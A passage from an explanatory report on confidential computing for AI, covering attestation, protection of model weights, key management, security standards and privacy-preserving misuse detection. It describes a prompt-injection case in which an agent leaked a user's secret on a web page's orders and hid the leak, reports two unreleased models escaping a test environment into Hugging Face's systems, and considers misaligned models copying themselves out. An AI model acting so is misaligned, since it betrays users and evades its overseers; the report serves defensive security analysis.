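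Anyone can read the code that Phala's dstack uses to check a machine, but TEE.fail demonstrated two unprotected applications that passed the check. Reading the code would not have warned a customer, because it correctly verified a signature made with a stolen key. Confident Security's verification library is also public, but it relies on NVIDIA's hosted verifier to check the GPU, so customers can read how the library requests a verdict but not how the verifier reaches it.

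A small service that rents its servers may have an advantage. It doesn't have physical access to them, so it would need the cloud company's help to read a customer's prompts through the hardware. But the service can still approve bad code by itself.

### Guarding the weights as well

The consumer services mainly protect prompts. Google and Meta own the models they run, so they don't need to hide the weights from themselves. In its account of PCC on Google Cloud, Apple makes promises about user data but not about weights, even though its model now runs in another company's data centre.

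In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference that would protect the hospital's prompts and the laboratory's weights. The prompts and weights would stay encrypted until they reached a protected environment, and the software there would receive the decryption keys only after its identity was verified. Anthropic presented the design as research, not as a service available to customers.

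Google DeepMind has since run a pilot that protected both the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the confidential questions used to test it (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*). Evaluators don't want a laboratory to see their questions, because it could train its next model on them and make the scores worthless. The laboratory, in turn, doesn't want to hand over its weights. A TEE allows the model to be tested on the questions without either side revealing its secret to the other. Flash-Lite is a small model from an older generation, so the pilot is weak evidence that a laboratory would do the same with its most valuable model.

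Google Cloud may offer a product for wider use. In November 2026, Google and AMD announced the TPU 8tx, which they call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Private AI Compute, which has used TPUs since 2025, unless it covers only TPUs that customers can rent or the earlier protection fell short of a full TEE. Google describes the earlier protection as "comparable", which is consistent with either explanation.

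According to AMD, as reported in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the new system's CPU checks each TPU's identity and security settings, then gives it direct access to protected memory. That would avoid the bounce buffers that still slow NVIDIA's GPUs. Google says the system isolates both model weights and data during use. It is aimed at governments and regulated companies that want to train models on private data. But Google has not published key security details. When the system was announced, Google still stated in its documentation that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

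## Which threats to user data and model weights does it leave open?

A TEE keeps the rest of the machine from reading a program's memory, but a thief can often get a prompt or a model in other ways. They can log in with a stolen password, trick the model into sending out a secret, or copy the weights before the laboratory encrypts them.

The table covers a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, and assumes that the client checks attestation properly.

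| Threat | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A host administrator copies memory | Covered | The CPU and GPU block the host's reads, though memory access patterns can still leak words from a prompt |
| Another tenant reads memory | Covered | The CPU separates virtual machines, and NVIDIA assigns each confidential GPU to only one of them |
| Someone attaches a physical probe | Partly | Encryption protects the PCIe link, but interposers have defeated the protection of server memory |
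| The service provider ships code that logs prompts | Not covered | The TEE runs the code it receives, and attestation helps only if somebody has reviewed that code |
| A thief uses stolen credentials | Partly | A host administrator's password gives access only to ciphertext, but a key manager's can unlock the weights and a user's opens that user's chats |
| The serving software has a flaw | Not covered | An attacker who takes over the program can read whatever the program can read |
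| A customer copies the model's behaviour through its answers | Not covered | The customer is entitled to the answers |
| A document contains malicious instructions | Not covered | The model reads the document inside the TEE and may obey it |
| The operator shuts the service down | Not covered | The operator controls the power, the network and the scheduling of workloads |
| A legitimate user asks for harmful help | Not covered | A TEE protects harmful prompts as well as harmless ones |

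### Leaks through the model's own output

In distillation, a customer copies a model's behaviour by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers. The copy is inexact, but the customer doesn't need the weights to make it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a model's outputs among the assets a laboratory has to protect. The laboratory can limit each customer's use of the model or look for suspicious patterns of questions, but the second defence requires a person or program to examine the prompts.

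Malicious instructions in a document can make a model act against its own user. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a confidential AI agent, a model that can use outside tools. The user told the agent a secret, asked it not to share it, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The web page that the agent fetched contained an instruction to send the secret to another address and not to mention doing so. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours.

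The researchers, who work at the company Acompany, built CORDE to make such leaks visible and don't claim that it prevents them. Before any user data leaves the TEE, the software must record the exact data, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. A second TEE holds the log, and the software sends nothing until that TEE confirms the entry. The user's client also checks that the service writes to the same log that the user reads, since a provider could otherwise keep two. In the example, the secret would still have leaked, but the log would have given the user proof of how. In a test with frequent calls to outside services, the logging made tasks take 0.44 percent longer.

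### Harm done by the workload

A TEE protects a workload from its host, but it doesn't stop the workload from harming others. Shiina and colleagues point out that a confidential virtual machine doesn't by itself restrict what a program sends over the network or writes to disk.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that two unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A TEE would have hidden the models' memory from whoever ran the machines, but it would not have changed the models' network access. It might also have made the incident harder to investigate.

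The host can still block network addresses, limit traffic and cut the power without reading the workload's memory. This lets the operator stop a workload that is attacking somebody else, but it also means the operator can shut down a service that a customer depends on.

### Where the weights are in plaintext

Confidential inference covers only the last stage, when a laboratory serves the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also describes how the laboratory prepares and stores the model, and warns that something as simple as an insecure backup can defeat the protection.

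| Stage | Plaintext outside a TEE? | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning | Yes, unless the job runs in a TEE | Copy a checkpoint |
| Testing and research before release | Yes, unless the tools run in a TEE | Copy the weights from a research machine |
| Encryption for release | Yes, until it finishes, and longer if anyone keeps the original | Copy the original or a backup |
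| Storage | No | Copy the ciphertext and wait for a chance to get the key |
| Key release | No, but the key may be outside a TEE | Change the release policy, or steal the key |
| Serving | No | Take over the serving software, or attack the hardware |

The early stages are the hardest to protect. Nobody has published a benchmark of confidential training across several servers, so the weights of the largest models are probably in plaintext for weeks or months. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies. A laboratory can secure its training servers as well as possible, then encrypt the weights and destroy the plaintext, or it can train and encrypt the model inside a TEE. The first still leaves the weights exposed during training. With either remedy, researchers would need tools that run inside a TEE to study or adjust the finished model.

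Once the weights are encrypted, their safety depends on the key management system. A laboratory can use its cloud company's system, which is convenient but risky. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over the laboratory's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage and uses "a simple policy edit" to get permission to decrypt them, without attacking a TEE. A leaked access token or a bribed employee could have the same effect.

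The laboratory could instead run the key system on its own machine, which it would have to build and secure, or inside the TEE, where the key never leaves protected memory. Running it inside the TEE is difficult because some virtual-machine TEEs have no persistent storage of their own, so a restart could destroy the key. In every case, the laboratory can log each decryption and keep the key system offline except when a server needs to load the model.

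The laboratory also has to revoke access to the key for flawed old releases of its serving program. An attacker could break into the computers that build the program and insert malicious code before anyone computes the program's hash. The hash would then match the laboratory's own release.

### What security standards ask for

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which shaped much of the later discussion. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should withstand the most capable states.

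For levels 4 and 5, the report strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it sets three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- A key generated and stored inside the TEE encrypts the weights.
- The code in the TEE is fixed in advance, audited and signed, and uses the weights only as the workload requires.

A careful laboratory could meet the second and third conditions today. It would struggle with the first, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on server memory from the protection they promise. SecurityWeek reported in June 2024 that the necessary measures, including hardware that never lets decrypted weights out, could take five years. The RAND team also considered it infeasible at the time to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

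Thiergart and colleagues turned level 5 into a draft standard in March 2026. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose advisers include security staff from AI laboratories. The draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and bases its building rules on those for rooms that hold classified intelligence. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

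Confidential computing is one of many layers of protection in this draft. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines rather than SGX enclaves. Each group is in a single building, runs only signed code and belongs to a network with no outside connection. Other layers include shielded rooms, background checks, inspection of hardware suppliers and a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

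The limit on outgoing data is meant to work even if everything else fails. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, or 2 terabytes. A server that produces 5,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes of text per token, needs to send only 20 kilobytes per second. At that rate, stealing the weights would take more than three years. But 1,000 such servers sharing one connection would need 1,000 times the capacity, and a thief who could use all of it would need only about 28 hours. The limit therefore suits a model that a laboratory uses internally, as in the draft, much better than a popular public service.

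Thiergart and colleagues also say that today's accelerators do not provide enough protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, GPU memory isolation and code checking depend on the CPU's TEE, so an attacker who defeats the CPU can undermine both. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base by letting the accelerator control access to its own memory. They warn that signing each piece of code is not enough, because approved operations that leak nothing alone can leak weights when combined. For example, one operation might copy weights into a buffer and another might export that buffer.

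Laboratories are probably well short of level 5. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4. The estimate is a guess, since laboratories don't publish their levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach level 5 faster.

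Even perfect protection of the weights would leave a laboratory's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind a model. An employee could pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, which a TEE cannot prevent.

### When the laboratory owns the machines as well

Confidential computing usually separates a customer from a cloud company. In a laboratory's own data centre, it separates employees from one another.

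A server administrator gains little from full control of the host, because the key broker releases the weights' key only to software approved by the people who set its policy. The hardware does less to stop technicians who can open the servers, so the laboratory needs guards and cameras to watch them. Researchers can do only what approved tools allow, as long as no plaintext copy of the weights remains elsewhere.

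The employees who approve code or edit the key policy have much more power, because a TEE enforces the rules they write. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, and vet employees more thoroughly the closer they get to the weights.

Executives can pressure or replace both approvers. To constrain the executives, the laboratory would have to require the signature of an outsider, such as an auditor, or give that outsider a share of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to block its own direct access to the weights from the start of training. But executives can undo this restriction if they can change the system that enforces it.

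AI models may become insiders too. Thiergart and colleagues consider whether a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out. Their first draft has no measures specifically for this. A model that writes a laboratory's serving code is in much the same position as a human developer, and a TEE would run its code just as it would run a developer's. Review by somebody other than the model, limits on outgoing data and a second approver would help more than memory encryption.

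### Can a provider detect misuse without reading prompts?

Providers check prompts for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack. If a TEE hides prompts from the provider, these checks have to run inside the TEE or on the user's device.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they want to use two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the policy covers whole sessions and will extend to future models of similar ability. Anthropic wants to find and analyse possible violations, but some companies with confidential data objected strongly.

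OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes a different approach called Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can share evidence in an appeal. The one exception to the rule against human review is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual checking.

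Customer-held keys protect stored data, but the detector still has to read plaintext. The August announcement doesn't mention a TEE or attestation for the detector, so a customer would have to take OpenAI's word that the detector reports nothing more.

OpenAI has since begun testing Private Inference, a service that could provide such proof. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that the service uses confidential computing and entered a closed test in November, and that Private Safety Processing has been rolling out to a small group of companies since September. It also says that Anthropic has opened a beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a misuse-control system that lets companies keep their own data. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how Private Inference works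 or when it will launch.

CORDE could support more transparent monitoring. A program inside the TEE would investigate the suspicious conversation and write a report for the provider, and the user would see exactly what the report contained. This would suit honest users, but malicious users would also learn how they were detected.

| Design | What the provider learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
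| Provider keeps conversations for a time | Potentially everything | Staff, thieves or a court order could reach the stored data |
| Detector sends a limited signal | Category and severity | The provider can't easily recognise a false alarm |
| Detector sends a report that the user can read | Whatever the report contains | A malicious user learns how to avoid detection |
| Detector runs on the user's device | Nothing, unless the device reports it | The user can study, alter or remove the detector |

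An alert that carries little information is private only if outsiders can check what triggers it. With 20 categories and five severity levels, an alert has 100 possible values and carries less than seven bits. But if the provider could secretly define a category as "mentions a merger with company X", a single bit would reveal a valuable secret. The attestation measurement therefore has to cover the detector and its rules, and an independent party has to review changes to them.

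#### The case for keeping conversations

OpenAI accepts that some serious misuse is visible only when a system considers many interactions together. A human investigator with the full text can also notice a new kind of attack that no detector recognises, and can recheck old conversations after an incident.

False alarms are another argument. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and a detector catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A provider that sees only the category and severity can't tell which alerts are correct. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI had given few details on how its system would handle false alarms.

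#### The case for keeping providers out

Stored conversations can be used for purposes other than safety. Ferreira (2026) reported in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to review ChatGPT logs, including some with personal information. The law may forbid a hospital from allowing such access, whatever the reason. A store of the most sensitive conversations is also an obvious target for theft.

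In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety controls without routine human access to data. He has a stake in this view because he leads work on private infrastructure at OpenAI, but he also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

The case for the limited signal is strongest for business customers. If a hospital employee misuses the model, the hospital has the full record and a reason to investigate. But if the attacker is the customer itself, or an individual with an anonymous account, nobody with access to the text has a reason to investigate. A provider whose model could give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack would need to refuse dangerous requests inside the TEE as they arrive, because it could do much less afterwards.

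### Proving claims to regulators and other states

Attestation could also let a laboratory prove facts about its own computation to a regulator, such as a particular model's score on a safety test, while the weights and the test questions stay secret, as in Google DeepMind's pilot. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes audits of this kind. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses attestation to tie an audit of private material to the code involved.

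These proposals depend more on the hardware being secure than ordinary confidential computing does, because the machine's owner is the party being examined. *Double Blind Evals* treats attestation reports as impossible for an enclave's owner to forge, and says that a cloud provider could not recover data by physically inspecting the memory. The interposer attacks of 2025 contradict both claims for current servers. An owner who wants to cheat has unlimited time with the machine and does not need to hide the equipment from anyone. *Agentic Witnessing* acknowledges that TEEs are vulnerable to side channels, including power analysis, which a machine's owner is well placed to attempt.

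A regulator would therefore need either hardware that resists tampering by its owner or inspectors and seals on the servers. It would also need to confirm that the laboratory later serves the same weights that were tested. Verification between states would also require trust in the chip maker. China would have little reason to accept an American company's certificate as proof of what an American laboratory had done, since the US government might be able to order the company to issue a false one.

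Proving that a state did not train a forbidden model is even harder. A report from one chip can show which program that chip loaded, but not what other chips ran. If a state declares 100,000 chips and hides 10,000, even perfect attestation of the declared chips would provide no information about the hidden ones. A treaty would need a reliable count of chips, from sales records, factory inspections or monitoring of electricity use, before attestation could establish that a state was keeping to a limit.
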